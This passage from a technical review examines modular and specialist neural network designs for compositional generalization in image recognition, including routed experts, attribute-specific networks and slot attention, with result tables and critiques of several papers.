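The four continual learners had some of the same help, because their shared starting network had already trained on the named objects, but it made little difference. ER scored 26% with this start and 19.78% from random weights in 2023, though other settings may also have differed. The learners then received only a number for each pair, ten pairs at a time, and one classifier had to cover all 100 pairs.

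*Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* describes this score as a measure of catastrophic forgetting. The experts can't forget, since they never train on a sequence of tasks. Quarantiello and colleagues consider it an advantage that the experts' accuracy is at its best from the first task. But a learner that follows CGQA's order first sees cars and buildings in the fifth of ten tasks, so it couldn't have had a car expert before then. Adding one later would also create a problem for the existing experts, whose "other" images never included cars.

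So a large win over continual learners was to be expected. The margin also depends on which method is used for comparison. RPSnet, a modular method from the 2023 comparison, scored 33.45% on this measure, better than any of the four that Quarantiello and colleagues ran. The network that Liao and colleagues trained on all the pairs at once scored 83.61%, 26 points more than the experts, without object names or cell positions. But unlike the experts, it had trained on 1,000 images of every pair in the test, so this isn't a fair comparison for new combinations either. The result does show that the images are not especially hard, and that the claim to surpass all other algorithms holds only for continual learners.

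Using experts saves computation, but less than it first appears. Each continual learner took about 3 hours and 45 minutes to train. Quarantiello and colleagues count no extra training time for the experts on CGQA, but the seven experts took 13 minutes each to train, about an hour and a half in total.

### The same experts with a fitted classifier

Quarantiello and colleagues also ran the benchmark's few-shot test on new pairs. They froze some or all of the experts, joined their features into one long vector and fitted a single-layer classifier on a few labelled examples. The table compares the results, in percent, with those of two ordinary networks from 2023.

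| Features | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Three experts | 18.82 |
| Five experts | 35.77 |
| Seven experts | 42.82 |
| Plain finetuning on the task sequence | 64.73 |
| Joint training on all pairs | 88.14 |

The settings seem to match, since Quarantiello and colleagues followed the benchmark's protocol of 300 few-shot tasks with frozen features. But they don't give the details of the fitting, and they give the sample size only as "few samples for each class", where Liao and colleagues specify ten images per pair. Such details can matter, since with DINOv2 a change of classifier alone moved the score on new pairs by about six points. The gap here is larger, with the specialists 22 points behind.

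Their explanation is that there were too few examples to train an effective classifier. That can't be the only reason, since the finetuned network presumably had equally few. The number of features may also contribute. Seven ResNet-18s produce 3,584 features per image, compared with 512 for one, so the classifier has seven times as many weights to fit on the same 100 pictures.

A more likely cause is the "other" output. The door, shirt and hat expert was trained to separate those three from everything else, but not to separate grass from tables, so its features may contain little information about the 18 kinds of object that fall under "other". This problem would be worst with few experts. Three experts together cover only nine kinds, while ten random pairs from CGQA's list involve about 13 different objects, by a rough calculation.

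The method of choosing experts may have made this worse. For each task, Quarantiello and colleagues added up each expert's highest raw score on every example image and kept the experts with the largest totals, reasoning that an expert gives higher scores to images of a familiar kind. If those scores included the "other" output, an expert that confidently chose "other" for every image would have ranked near the top. The 42.82 figure is the most reliable of the three because it uses all seven experts, so the selection method doesn't affect it.

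It's also unclear whether the experts received whole images or separate cells in this test. With whole images, each expert would have to process two objects and two black cells at once, which it never did in training.

For comparison, the finetuned network scored 40.32 on pairs of objects it had never trained on. So the experts' features for their own 21 kinds were hardly more useful than an ordinary network's features for unfamiliar objects, even if the two tests aren't equally hard. The good zero-shot result came from the hand-designed cutting and joining.

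### Separate networks for separate questions

A car's colour cannot be cropped out of an image as an object can, so each attribute specialist receives the whole image and classifies one attribute, such as colour or viewpoint. This avoids false alarms because every car has a colour and a viewpoint, so there is always a correct answer, and no two specialists classify the same attribute.

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested this design in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. In their example, a network is trained on images of a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, then has to identify both the model and the viewpoint of a Thunderbird seen from the side. They compared two versions of ResNet-18. The Shared version uses the same convolutional layers for both tasks, with separate final layers for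 each. The Separate version uses a complete network for each task.

The test images included photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, handwritten digits in nine positions or nine sizes, and rendered street scenes with five car models. For each dataset, Madan and colleagues held out one combination from every row and column of the grid of categories and viewpoints. They varied how many of the remaining combinations appeared in training, but kept the number of training images the same.

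Shared networks were slightly better than Separate networks on seen combinations but much worse on unseen ones. Choosing an architecture by its ordinary test accuracy would therefore favour the wrong design. Separate networks have more neurons, but Madan and colleagues also tried networks that branch partway through and concluded that the added width gave no advantage.

They then looked for a cause in individual neurons. A useful neuron for recognising a Thunderbird should be selective, meaning that it responds more to Thunderbirds than to other cars, and it should respond equally from every viewpoint. With activity scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their scores are

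$$S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}), \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S\,I}$$

Here $\hat a$ is the neuron's average activity for its preferred category, $\bar a$ is its average for the others, and $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its highest and lowest activity for the preferred category across viewpoints. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.9 for a Thunderbird from the front, 0.7 from the side, and 0.2 on average for other cars. Then $S = 0.6$, $I = 0.8$ and $\Gamma \approx 0.69$. If its activity from the side falls to 0.1, the neuron now detects front views of Thunderbirds, and $\Gamma$ drops to about 0.29. For neurons that prefer a viewpoint, category and viewpoint swap roles.

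A neuron can't both track an object's category and ignore it, so a network that identifies both category and viewpoint needs two populations of neurons. Networks with higher specialisation scores did better on unseen combinations, which is only a correlation but fits this explanation. In a shared network, a feature that detects a Thunderbird from the front helps with both tasks, whereas in a separate network it helps with only one.

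### Explicitly disentangled networks

Camposampiero and colleagues extended the Separate design from two attributes to as many as six. Their explicitly disentangled (ED) model uses one ResNet-18 per attribute. It also differs from the earlier design in that its last step gives each value of an attribute, such as each of six sizes, a fixed vector and picks the value whose vector is most similar to the network's features. An ordinary classifier learns a set of weights for each value.

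Those vectors come from a random vector $z$ by way of the Fourier transform $F$:

$$z(i) = F^{-1}\big((Fz)^{\alpha i}\big)$$

The vectors for neighbouring values $i$ and $i+1$ are similar, and the similarity falls off as values get further apart. The designers set how quickly it falls for each attribute, slowly for graded attributes such as size and quickly for unordered attributes such as type. ED is therefore given information about which values are close to each other, which an ordinary ResNet-18 has to learn. This helped only slightly on average, with a clear improvement on dSprites and slightly worse results on MPI3D.

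### One encoder per attribute, one shared network

A full network per attribute gets expensive, so Camposampiero and colleagues also designed Attribute Invariant Networks (AINs), which duplicate only the first convolutional layer. An AIN computes its answer for attribute $i$ as

$$f_i(x) = g_i\big(m(h_i(x))\big)$$

Each attribute $i$ has its own encoder $h_i$ and final classifier $g_i$. Between the encoder and classifier is a large network $m$ that all attributes share. Each encoder's output passes through $m$ separately.

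This changes what each part learns from. Training adjusts every weight according to the gradient of the loss, which is the sum of the errors on all the attributes:

$$L = \sum_{j} L_j\big(g_j(m(h_j(x)))\big)$$

The shape encoder's weights $\theta_{\text{shape}}$ appear in only one term of this sum, so $\partial L/\partial \theta_{\text{shape}} = \partial L_{\text{shape}}/\partial \theta_{\text{shape}}$, and errors in predicting colour don't change them. In an ordinary network, a single encoder contributes to every term, so every error adjusts it. The weights of $m$ still receive gradients from all the attributes, so most of an AIN is trained like an ordinary network.

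Camposampiero and colleagues' invariance theorem proves only that colour errors don't adjust the shape encoder. This is weaker than their definition of attribute invariance, which requires that changing an object's colour leave the score of its shape prediction unchanged. The shape encoder still receives the colours in the image and can use them. If the training set has no red cubes, for example, a shape network can lower its own error by treating red as evidence against a cube, and nothing in the gradient of the shape loss discourages this. The same is true of ED. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge this, describing both designs as promoting independence between attributes without guaranteeing it.

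### What separation gained

The table gives the percentage of images for which each model got every attribute right. The test is the orthotopic split at $c = 1$, where some pairs of values never occur together in training. Each score is the average of three training runs.

| Dataset | Attributes | ResNet-18 | AIN | ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 3 | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| MPI3D | 6 | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
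| CLEVR | 4 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| Cars3D | 3 | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |

ED also improved on ResNet-18 in the other two datasets, from 85.5% to 96.1% on Shapes3D and from 21.4% to 61.3% on dSprites.

Camposampiero and colleagues report average improvements of 21.38 points for ED and 23.43 points for AINs, but the two figures use different baselines. ED is compared with ConvNeXt, the strongest family of ordinary networks in the study, while AINs are compared with a plain ResNet-18. Measured against the same ResNet-18, ED gains about 31 points on average over the six datasets, so the smaller AIN delivers roughly three-quarters of the benefit of full separation. I-RAVEN accounts for a large part of both averages, since ED gained 65 points there and the AIN gained 55.

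Size alone doesn't explain the gains. ResNet-101 scored only 34% on I-RAVEN, compared with ED's 76%, even though it has about 44 million weights, more than the total in the three ResNet-18s that ED uses for that dataset.

The advantage of specialists depends on how hard the split is. On the easy dSprites split at $c = 3$, ResNet-18 scores 97.9% and ED scores 97.2%, so that test alone would show no benefit from specialists. On I-RAVEN at $c = 2$, ED reaches 96% while ResNet-18 stays at 18%.

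With three to six attributes, ED has three to six times as many weights as one ResNet-18. Camposampiero and colleagues give its overhead as 300% to 600%, but this seems to be its total size, so the extra would be 200% to 500%. An AIN adds between 6.4% and 16%. This saves memory but little computation, because the network has to run $m$ once per attribute. With six attributes, an AIN does nearly as much arithmetic per image as ED.

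The gains also held on a version of MPI3D with some corrupted labels and two unlabelled attributes. At $c = 1$, ED scored 71.1%, the AIN 46.8% and a ResNet-50 38.1%. At $c = 2$ and $c = 3$, the AIN and ED scored about the same, both about eight to ten points above the ResNet-50.

### Accuracy that separation doesn't recover

Even with a whole network for each attribute, ED gets more than half of the Cars3D images wrong at $c = 1$, though it scores 95% on new images of seen combinations. The way the data is split may explain this. The dataset contains computer renderings of 183 car models, each from 24 directions and four heights. Seventy of the cars appear in training from only 15 of the directions and two of the heights, or 30 views out of 96. The specialist for car type must then recognise those cars from angles missing from their training images, and a separate specialist for direction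 doesn't teach it what they look like from those angles.

On other datasets, whether separation works can depend on chance. On the pairwise test of shape and size in dSprites, where most ordinary networks scored zero, ED averaged 84% over five runs, with a standard error of 16 points. Four nearly perfect runs and one at about 21% would produce these figures, and the scores on a separate validation combination fit this pattern even more closely, with one run near zero. All five runs used the same architecture and data. One of them probably found a shortcut, most likely by letting the shape network use size. A single training run of a modular model is therefore weak evidence of whether the design works.

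The average also doesn't show how much each attribute contributes to failure. If the errors were independent, ED's 70.8% on MPI3D would correspond to 94% accuracy per attribute, compared with 86% for ResNet-18. That eight-point lead grows to 29 points under exact match, which requires all six attributes to be right.

### What specialists need to know in advance

The ordinary ResNet-18 in these experiments trained on the same attribute labels as the AIN and ED, and Madan and colleagues gave both of their versions the same two labels per image. Differences in accuracy therefore come from the architecture, except that ED also had information about neighbouring values. The object experts' results can't be attributed to architecture in the same way, because the models they were compared with trained on different labels.

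A fair test of object specialists on CGQA would give every model the same object labels. An ordinary network could train on the two-object images with 21 yes-or-no outputs, one for each kind of object, and the specialists could train on the same images, one network per kind. If the specialists also train on separate cells, the ordinary network should too. Quarantiello and colleagues ran no comparable test, and Camposampiero and colleagues studied attributes rather than objects.

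The need for labels limits where these designs can be used. For ED and AINs, someone must list the attributes beforehand and label each one. An unlabelled attribute gets no specialist but can still affect the other specialists, because every network receives the whole image. Camposampiero and colleagues leave photographs such as those in COCO and ImageNet to future work, because nobody has a full list of the factors that vary in them. The object experts need a name and a bounding box for every training object, and Quarantiello and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only on artificial images. COBJ has bounding boxes in its source data but no grid, so a system of this kind would first have to find the objects in each photograph.

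When a picture contains several objects, attribute specialists have the same problem as a single averaged vector. They produce separate lists of colours and shapes, which don't show which colour belongs to which shape.

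## Letting the network learn its own specialists

With a learned router, the designer doesn't need to list and label the objects or attributes in advance. The designer supplies several modules without saying what each is for, adds a router, and trains everything together on the final answers. One module may then come to handle shirts and another grass. In experiments, training usually does divide the work among the modules, but the division seldom matches the concepts.

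### Training modules and a router together

Each of $M$ modules computes its own answer $\hat y_m$ from the input $x$, and the network's answer is a weighted sum:

$$\hat y = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(x)\,\hat y_m(x), \qquad p_m(x) = \frac{\exp g_m(x)}{\sum_{j}\exp g_j(x)}$$

Here $g_m$ is a raw score for module $m$, and the second formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. This design is usually called a mixture of experts. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) studies a version in which each module computes its own raw score.

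In this form every module runs on every input. A sparse router runs only the $k$ modules with the highest scores. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization*, write its weights as

$$a_j(x) = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\exp g_j(x)}{\sum_{t\in J(x)}\exp g_t(x)} & j\in J(x)\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $J(x)$ is the set of $k$ chosen modules. If four modules score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and $k=2$, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and the others don't run.

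The modules and the router learn from the same error $L$. If the router is a separate component, the gradients for the weights $\theta_m$ of module $m$ and for its raw score are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_m} = p_m\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat y}\,\frac{\partial \hat y_m}{\partial \theta_m}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial g_m} = p_m\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat y}\,(\hat y_m - \hat y)$$

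So a module learns from an image in proportion to its weight on that image, and the router raises a module's score when that module's answer would have moved the combined answer closer to the correct one. Neither formula has a term for shirts or grass, so training can settle on any division of work that lowers the training error.

### Collapse and poor specialisation

The factor $p_m$ in both gradients makes early differences grow. A module that starts out slightly better gets more weight and so learns faster, while a module with almost no weight hardly learns. Under sparse routing, a module that is never in the top $k$ gets no gradient. If this goes far enough, a few modules handle every input and the rest go unused, which researchers call collapse.

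Modules can also be used equally often without corresponding to individual concepts. For example, a router could send each of the four training pairs from the first section, such as {door, shirt} and {grass, table}, to its own module. Every training answer would be right and the modules would be used evenly, but there would be no module for shirts, and none of the four would suit a picture of grass with a shirt.

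Mittal and colleagues measure the two failures separately, on tasks where the tester knows which of $R$ rules produced each example and the network has exactly $R$ modules. Two of their measures are

$$C_W = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m), \qquad S_{\text{IMI}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\log R}\sum_{m,r} p(m,r)\log\frac{p(m,r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}$$

$C_W$ measures how underused the least-used module is, and $S_{\text{IMI}}$ measures how weakly the choice of module depends on the rule. Zero is the best score for both. The results for four rules and four modules are as follows.

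| Routing | $C_W$ (collapse) | $S_{\text{IMI}}$ (poor specialisation) |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule has its own module | 0 | 0 |
| All modules share every rule equally | 0 | 1 |
| One module is idle and another covers two rules | 1 | 0.25 |

An even workload is therefore no evidence of specialisation. A tester could make similar measurements on CGQA by filling one cell of the grid at a time and recording the router's weights for each of the 21 kinds of object. Only the measurement requires the objects' names, so the network can still train without them.

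### What correct routing is worth

To find out how much specialisation matters, Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks on made-up rules. In the simplest task, the input is two random numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a tag $c$, and the answer is $\alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$. The tag determines the coefficients, so an ideal network would have one module per tag value. Other versions of the task suit attention layers and recurrent networks. The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32, and each setting had five network sizes, five random sets of rules and five training runs per set.

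They compared four designs:

- a monolithic network that receives the numbers and the tag;
- a modular network whose weights can depend on both;
- a modular network whose router sees only the tag;
- a modular network with the correct assignment supplied, so that the tag itself switches on the right module.

With enough capacity, the monolithic network can compute anything the other three can. The modular network with correct assignment is the most restricted, so if it does better, it must be because training finds a good solution more easily.

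The modular network given the correct assignment did better than the monolithic network in most comparisons, and it learned faster. Its advantage was large when there were many rules. With only a few, the monolithic network did about as well and sometimes better. The modular network that learned its own assignment usually beat the monolithic one, but often by a small margin, so end-to-end training achieved little of the benefit of correct assignment. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew, which is when specialisation would have helped most.

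Restricting the router to the tag helped somewhat, which means that the numbers had partly interfered with the ordinary router's choices. But specialisation improved only marginally. Even when the router received only the tag, which identified the rule, training did not reliably give each rule its own module.

The study's inputs are not images, so the result is probably optimistic for vision. Photographs don't come with tags such as "grass", so a router has to recognise the grass before it can send it to a grass module. On the other hand, Mittal and colleagues tuned no settings and used none of the incentives that designers add to prevent collapse, such as a penalty for uneven load. The harder tests use a wider range of input numbers or longer sequences, not held-out combinations, so the study does not measure a compositional gap and is evidence about routing only.

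### RPSnet and MNTDP on CGQA and COBJ

Neither of the two modular methods in the 2023 benchmark results routes individual images by their content. RPSnet selects modules at random in each layer and limits forgetting with replayed images and a penalty on changes. For each new task, MNTDP reuses frozen modules from earlier tasks or adds new ones, depending on what improves accuracy on that task. A CGQA task consists of ten pairs of objects, so this selection doesn't particularly favour modules that specialise in a single object, such as a shirt.

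The table compares each method with rivals tested under the same conditions. $H_n$ again combines the results of the tests on new combinations, and the gaps are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Benchmark and head | Method | $H_n$ | Seen | New | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGQA, one head | RPSnet | 59.94 | 64.22 | 59.80 | 4.42 |
| | ER (replay) | 68.46 | 77.27 | 71.38 | 5.89 |
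| CGQA, head per task | MNTDP | 47.39 | 52.28 | 47.27 | 5.01 |
| | Plain finetuning | 69.66 | 75.32 | 70.32 | 5.00 |
| COBJ, one head | RPSnet | 70.47 | 78.82 | 73.26 | 5.56 |
| | LwF | 52.49 | 59.37 | 55.10 | 4.27 |
| | Joint training | 69.79 | 83.38 | 72.70 | 10.68 |
| COBJ, head per task | MNTDP | 50.49 | 57.20 | 51.89 | 5.31 |
| | ER (replay) | 52.82 | 58.91 | 54.40 | 4.51 |

On CGQA, RPSnet has a smaller gap than replay only because it does worse on both kinds of pair. MNTDP has the same gap as plain finetuning, but its accuracy is 23 points lower on both kinds. It still handled its trained tasks fairly well, classifying 68.98% of ordinary test images correctly against 72.46% for finetuning, but what its modules had learned was of little use outside those tasks.

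RPSnet outperformed every other continual learner on COBJ, and on new combinations it did about as well as joint training. Its advantage comes from better features in general, not from modularity helping with new combinations in particular. It led LwF, the next best method with one head, by 19 points on seen combinations, 18 on new ones and 17 on objects that never occurred in training. Both methods lost about 7% of their accuracy on new combinations relative to seen ones.

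Liao and colleagues attribute the CGQA results to the modules reusing knowledge that isn't compositional enough. They argue that freezing a module that serves old tasks helps with a new task only if the module already matches something that recurs. They also suggest that forgetting is a smaller problem on CGQA than on COBJ, so protection against it helps less there. Both explanations are plausible, but the second doesn't account for MNTDP falling so far below finetuning, which has no protection.

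### How finely to divide the work

Mittal and colleagues always gave the network as many modules as there were rules, but with photographs nobody knows the right number. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) studied this with networks that answer questions about pictures by chaining modules. To answer "Is the green object left of the 2?", such a network needs modules to find something green, find a 2 and compare their positions. They supplied the correct chain for each question, so routing errors couldn't affect the results, and varied only which sub-tasks shared weights.

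The designs ranged from a single module that did everything to a separate module for each sub-task, such as detecting green. In between, one module served a group of related sub-tasks, such as all the colours. Researchers can choose the arrangement separately for the image encoder, the modules in the middle and the final classifier.

The main test used handwritten digits with 450 possible combinations of digit, colour, size and lighting. All versions of the network were close to perfect on familiar combinations. On new ones, the versions with a separate image encoder for each group of sub-tasks, such as all the colours, did best, by about 15 points in some cases. Versions with one module per sub-task came next, and the fully shared network did worst. The order stayed the same with ten times as many training examples, so lack of data doesn't explain why one module per sub-task did worse than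 one encoder per group. Perhaps a colour encoder learns to ignore shape because it is trained on five colours across many shapes, while an encoder for green alone is trained on only a few green shapes.

Where the network was divided mattered more than how much of it was divided. Networks with separate image encoders and everything else shared clearly beat those with a shared encoder and separate later modules. The Attribute Invariant Networks described earlier also divide the network early, duplicating only the first layer.

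The researchers then changed Vector-NMN, the best network of this kind at the time, by giving it one image encoder for each of eight groups of sub-tasks. They tested it on CLEVR-CoGenT, in which cubes and cylinders swap their permitted colours between training and testing. Accuracy on new combinations rose from 73.2% to 77.3%, but accuracy on familiar ones fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. The gap therefore shrank from 24.8 points to 17.1, but nearly half of that reduction came from doing worse on familiar combinations. Accuracy rose by 12 points on questions about an object's shape and by 7 on questions about its colour, the two types that the missing combinations harm most. On questions that compare two objects, accuracy rose by 13 points when asking whether they have the same size but fell by 10 when asking whether they have the same shape.

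### How many experts to run at once

If a sparse router picks one expert for a whole image, a picture of grass and a shirt can't go to both a grass expert and a shirt expert. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the usual one or two active experts are too few for tasks that combine several parts. They trained transformers with eight experts per layer on SRAVEN, symbolic puzzles that each combine several of eight rules, and kept a quarter of the rule combinations out of training.

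Using a single expert performed worst at every difficulty. Two experts did about as well as larger numbers on easy puzzles but fell behind as the puzzles combined more rules. For puzzles with four or more rules, the best number of active experts was roughly the number of rules. Zhao and colleagues take this to suggest that experts may specialise in rules, although a larger active network might also do better on harder puzzles without such specialisation.

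Their other experiment is weaker. They varied the number of active experts per token in Mixtral, a language model trained with two, while it wrote short texts that had to combine several language skills. With two experts, Mixtral got full marks on every text with one or two skills and on none with four. With four or five experts, it got full marks on about a fifth of the four-skill texts, and the published error bars are consistent with a single success in five attempts. A sample that small can't show which number of experts is best.

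They also offer a theory, which models the total error as

$$O\!\left(\frac{N^2}{k}\right) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{N k\, d_N}{m}\log\frac{T}{k}}\right)$$

for $N$ skills, $T$ experts of which $k$ are active, $m$ training examples and a router of complexity $d_N$. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the best $k$ lies somewhere between one or two experts and all of them. But at $k=T$ the logarithm is zero, so the second term vanishes just as the first reaches its minimum, and the formula as written always favours running every expert. It also assumes that the experts divide the combinations evenly and without overlap, which is the kind of specialisation that Mittal and colleagues' networks failed to reach. The puzzle experiments are better evidence than the formula, and they involve no images.

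### Routed experts inside CLIP

Recent work on recognising unseen attribute-object pairs puts small experts inside a pretrained model. In *EVA*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) observe that "blue" means something different in a blue car and a blue sky, so a single feature for "blue" suits neither well. The published version, *Decoupling Primitive with Experts* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), has the same design and main scores and adds further tests.

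EVA keeps CLIP's weights frozen and adds an adapter, a small trainable component, to every layer of both encoders. Each adapter contains a router, one shared expert that always runs and eight routed experts, of which two run at a time. For a token $h$, which is the vector for one image patch or one piece of text, the adapter computes

$$E_0(h) + \sum_{i=1}^{8} G_i(h)\,E_i(h)$$

where $E_0$ is the shared expert and $G$ holds the sparse weights. Because the router works on tokens, patches of grass and patches of shirt could in principle go to different experts within one image. A further step, which the researchers call semantic variant alignment, treats the outputs of different experts in the last image layer as alternative views of the picture. During training it matches the attribute and the object each to the view that fits best.

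The table gives closed-world accuracy in percent. MIT-States shows objects in different states, UT-Zappos shows shoes, and C-GQA, spelled with a hyphen, is the attribute-object dataset.

| Model | MIT-States seen | MIT-States unseen | UT-Zappos seen | UT-Zappos unseen | C-GQA seen | C-GQA unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 30.2 | 46.0 | 15.8 | 49.1 | 7.5 | 25.0 |
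| EVA | 51.2 | 55.0 | 71.2 | 79.6 | 47.1 | 44.6 |

The difference between seen and unseen accuracy doesn't measure a compositional gap here, because the two are tested with different candidate lists. Testers add a bias to the scores of all unseen pairs and vary it, and each column reports accuracy at the most favourable bias. On C-GQA, the model then chooses among only 923 unseen pairs for an image of an unseen pair, but among 5,592 seen pairs for an image of a seen pair. That is why CLIP, which had trained on neither of the benchmark's lists, scores so much higher on the unseen pairs. In the open-world test, where all 278,362 possible pairs are candidates, EVA's unseen accuracy on C-GQA drops to 13.3%.

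Judging the experts requires separating their effect from that of CLIP and from that of adding any adapter at all. Zhang and colleagues report the results needed to do this for C-GQA, although in different tables. AUC is the area under the curve of seen against unseen accuracy as the bias varies, so it reflects both accuracies.

| Version | Seen | Unseen | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP with learned prompts | 38.3 | 32.5 | 10.4 |
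| Shared expert only, no routing | 45.3 | 42.4 | 16.7 |
| One routed expert active | 47.1 | 43.8 | 18.0 |
| Two routed experts active (EVA) | 47.1 | 44.6 | 18.8 |
| All eight routed experts active | 46.4 | 42.9 | 17.5 |

EVA gains 12.1 points on unseen pairs over frozen CLIP with prompts, and 9.9 of those points come without any routed experts. Routing adds the other 2.2, along with 1.8 on seen pairs, so it helps new combinations hardly more than familiar ones. Even this small gain may not come entirely from routing, because with only a shared expert the alignment step presumably has just one view of the image to choose from. Every variant in the ablation also starts from the same pretrained CLIP, so the ablation can't show how routed experts would affect a network that had never encountered the "unseen" pairs.

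The experts in EVA also carry very uneven loads. Two of the eight process most of the attribute tokens, and a different two are the busiest for objects. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as specialisation. The loads do show that the router distinguishes attributes from objects, but partial collapse can also leave a few experts busy, and the load figures don't show whether any expert corresponds to one concept. The AUC fell from 18.8 to 18.0 with a penalty that forced an even load, and from 18.8 to 18.5 with separate sets of experts for attributes and objects. By contrast, separation helped a great deal in the hand-assigned designs of the previous section. Those networks learned from scratch, which may explain part of the difference.

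A later re-run casts doubt on EVA's scores. Liu, Li and Niu (2026), in *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, rebuilt the method from its description and got an AUC of 11.9 on C-GQA instead of 18.8, with unseen accuracy of 32.0% instead of 44.6%. On MIT-States their AUC for EVA was 18.2, below the 20.2 that Zhang and colleagues report for frozen CLIP with prompts alone. A method that only adds trainable parts to that baseline shouldn't score below it, so the re-run may have missed some detail, and it was done by researchers with a competing method. But their re-run of another method, ClusPro, came out slightly above its published AUC on C-GQA, so their re-runs did not always give low scores. Settling the matter would require running Zhang and colleagues' own code.

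Liu and colleagues' own method has adapters in both encoders of CLIP but no routed experts. It estimates what an unseen pair looks like by adding and subtracting the offsets between each pair's average image and its text. For sliced bread, it takes the offset for sliced tomato, subtracts the one for fresh tomato and adds the one for fresh bread. This is the rule for additive features from the section on causes. The method reached 42.8% on unseen C-GQA pairs and 55.4% on MIT-States, against EVA's published 44.6% and 55.0%, with about a sixth as many trainable weights. So routed experts aren't necessary for scores at this level.

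The method contains one small learned router, a gate that sets the balance for each image between the estimate from other objects and a second estimate from the same object in other states. When Liu and colleagues replaced the gate with a fixed half-and-half mix on MIT-States, the AUC fell from 24.3 to 24.2, and the best harmonic mean of seen and unseen accuracy rose from 40.9 to 41.1.

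## Separating the objects before recognising them

The third kind of design divides the picture into objects and applies the same recogniser to each one, so it needs no specialists for a router to choose between. Quarantiello and colleagues' object experts already benefited from such a division, but CGQA's grid gave them the boundaries between objects. In a photograph the network has to find the objects itself, usually with slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*.

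### How slots compete for an image

A backbone first turns the image into $N$ feature vectors $x_1,\dots,x_N$, one per patch. Slot attention then condenses them into $K$ slots, often seven.

1. Each slot $s_j$ starts as a random vector. All the slots draw from the same distribution, whose mean and spread the network learns.
2. Each patch divides its attention among the slots according to how well it matches them:
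$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp M_{ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp M_{il}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\,k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)$$
Here $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps into a space of dimension $D$.
3. Each slot collects a weighted average of the patches, $u_j = \sum_i a_{ij}\,v(x_i) \,/ \sum_i a_{ij}$, where $v$ is another learned map.
4. A small recurrent network, the GRU, combines $u_j$ with the old slot to give the new one.
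5. Steps 2 to 4 run three times.

Suppose we have two slots, A and B, and two patches, one of shirt and one of grass. By chance, the shirt patch scores 1 with A and 0 with B, and the grass patch scores 0 with A and 1 with B. The shirt patch then gives 73% of its attention to A, so A becomes 73% shirt and 27% grass. A now resembles the shirt more. If the difference in scores grows to 2 in the next round, A's share of the shirt patch rises to 88%.

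The slots compete for patches because the sum in step 2 runs over the slots, so each patch's weight must be divided among them. In ordinary attention, each slot's weights add up to 1 over the patches, so both slots could attend to the shirt and ignore the grass.

The unsupervised version learns without object labels. A decoder redraws the image from the slots, one slot at a time, and training reduces the error in the combined image. Each slot can hold only a limited amount of information, so it can store a coherent region more easily than scattered pieces of several objects.

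All the slots share the same weights and differ only in their random starting vectors, so if two slots swapped starting vectors, they would swap results. No slot is reserved for a particular object. A shirt may land in slot 2 in one picture and slot 5 in the next, and a single classifier has to recognise it in both. That classifier is trained on the objects in every slot, whereas an expert tied to particular objects has its own weights, which learn mainly from those objects.

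Sharing also lets the number of slots change after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots on rendered scenes of up to six objects, and it still separated the objects well when tested with eleven slots on scenes of up to ten. But these scenes were clean and synthetic, and even then the model cut the images into stripes in one of five training runs on a dataset of simple blocks. Locatello and colleagues expected complicated textures and backgrounds to cause trouble, so later systems for photographs reconstruct the features of a pretrained vision transformer instead of the pixels.

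A slot can only separate objects as well as the features it averages do. Because a vision transformer mixes information across the image, a slot that covers exactly the shirt may still contain information about the grass.

### CompSLOT: using slots to train an ordinary classifier

Liao and colleagues published CompSLOT in 2026, three years after their benchmark. CompSLOT is a three-stage add-on for existing continual learners.

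It first divides the patch features of a frozen vision transformer into ten slots. Some of these hold background, so CompSLOT next compares each slot with a learned key vector and sums the slots with weights that favour the best matches. A further loss pulls the summaries of images from one class together, which steers the key towards objects that recur in that class. Finally, CompSLOT compares the summaries of all the images in a training batch and passes the pattern of similarities on to the classifier:

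$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\log\frac{d_{ij}}{o_{ij}}$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error, $d_{ij}$ is the normalised similarity between the slot summaries of images $i$ and $j$, $o_{ij}$ is the normalised similarity between the classifier's output scores for them, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term.

This provides some of the information that CGQA's labels leave out. The summaries of {door, shirt} and {shirt, table} both contain a shirt, so the extra term pushes the classifier towards similar scores for the two, even though no one has labelled the shirt. But the term compares only images in the same batch, so it can't link the two pairs if they belong to different tasks, unless the learner replays old images.

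CompSLOT uses its slots only to train a network, which then classifies images without separating the objects in them. When Liao and colleagues classified directly from the slot summaries instead, accuracy on the trained pairs with the learner RanPAC fell from 65.8% to 41.6%.

The table shows CGQA results in percent, before and after adding CompSLOT. The ordinary test covers all 100 trained pairs after the last task. The gaps come from the published few-shot scores.

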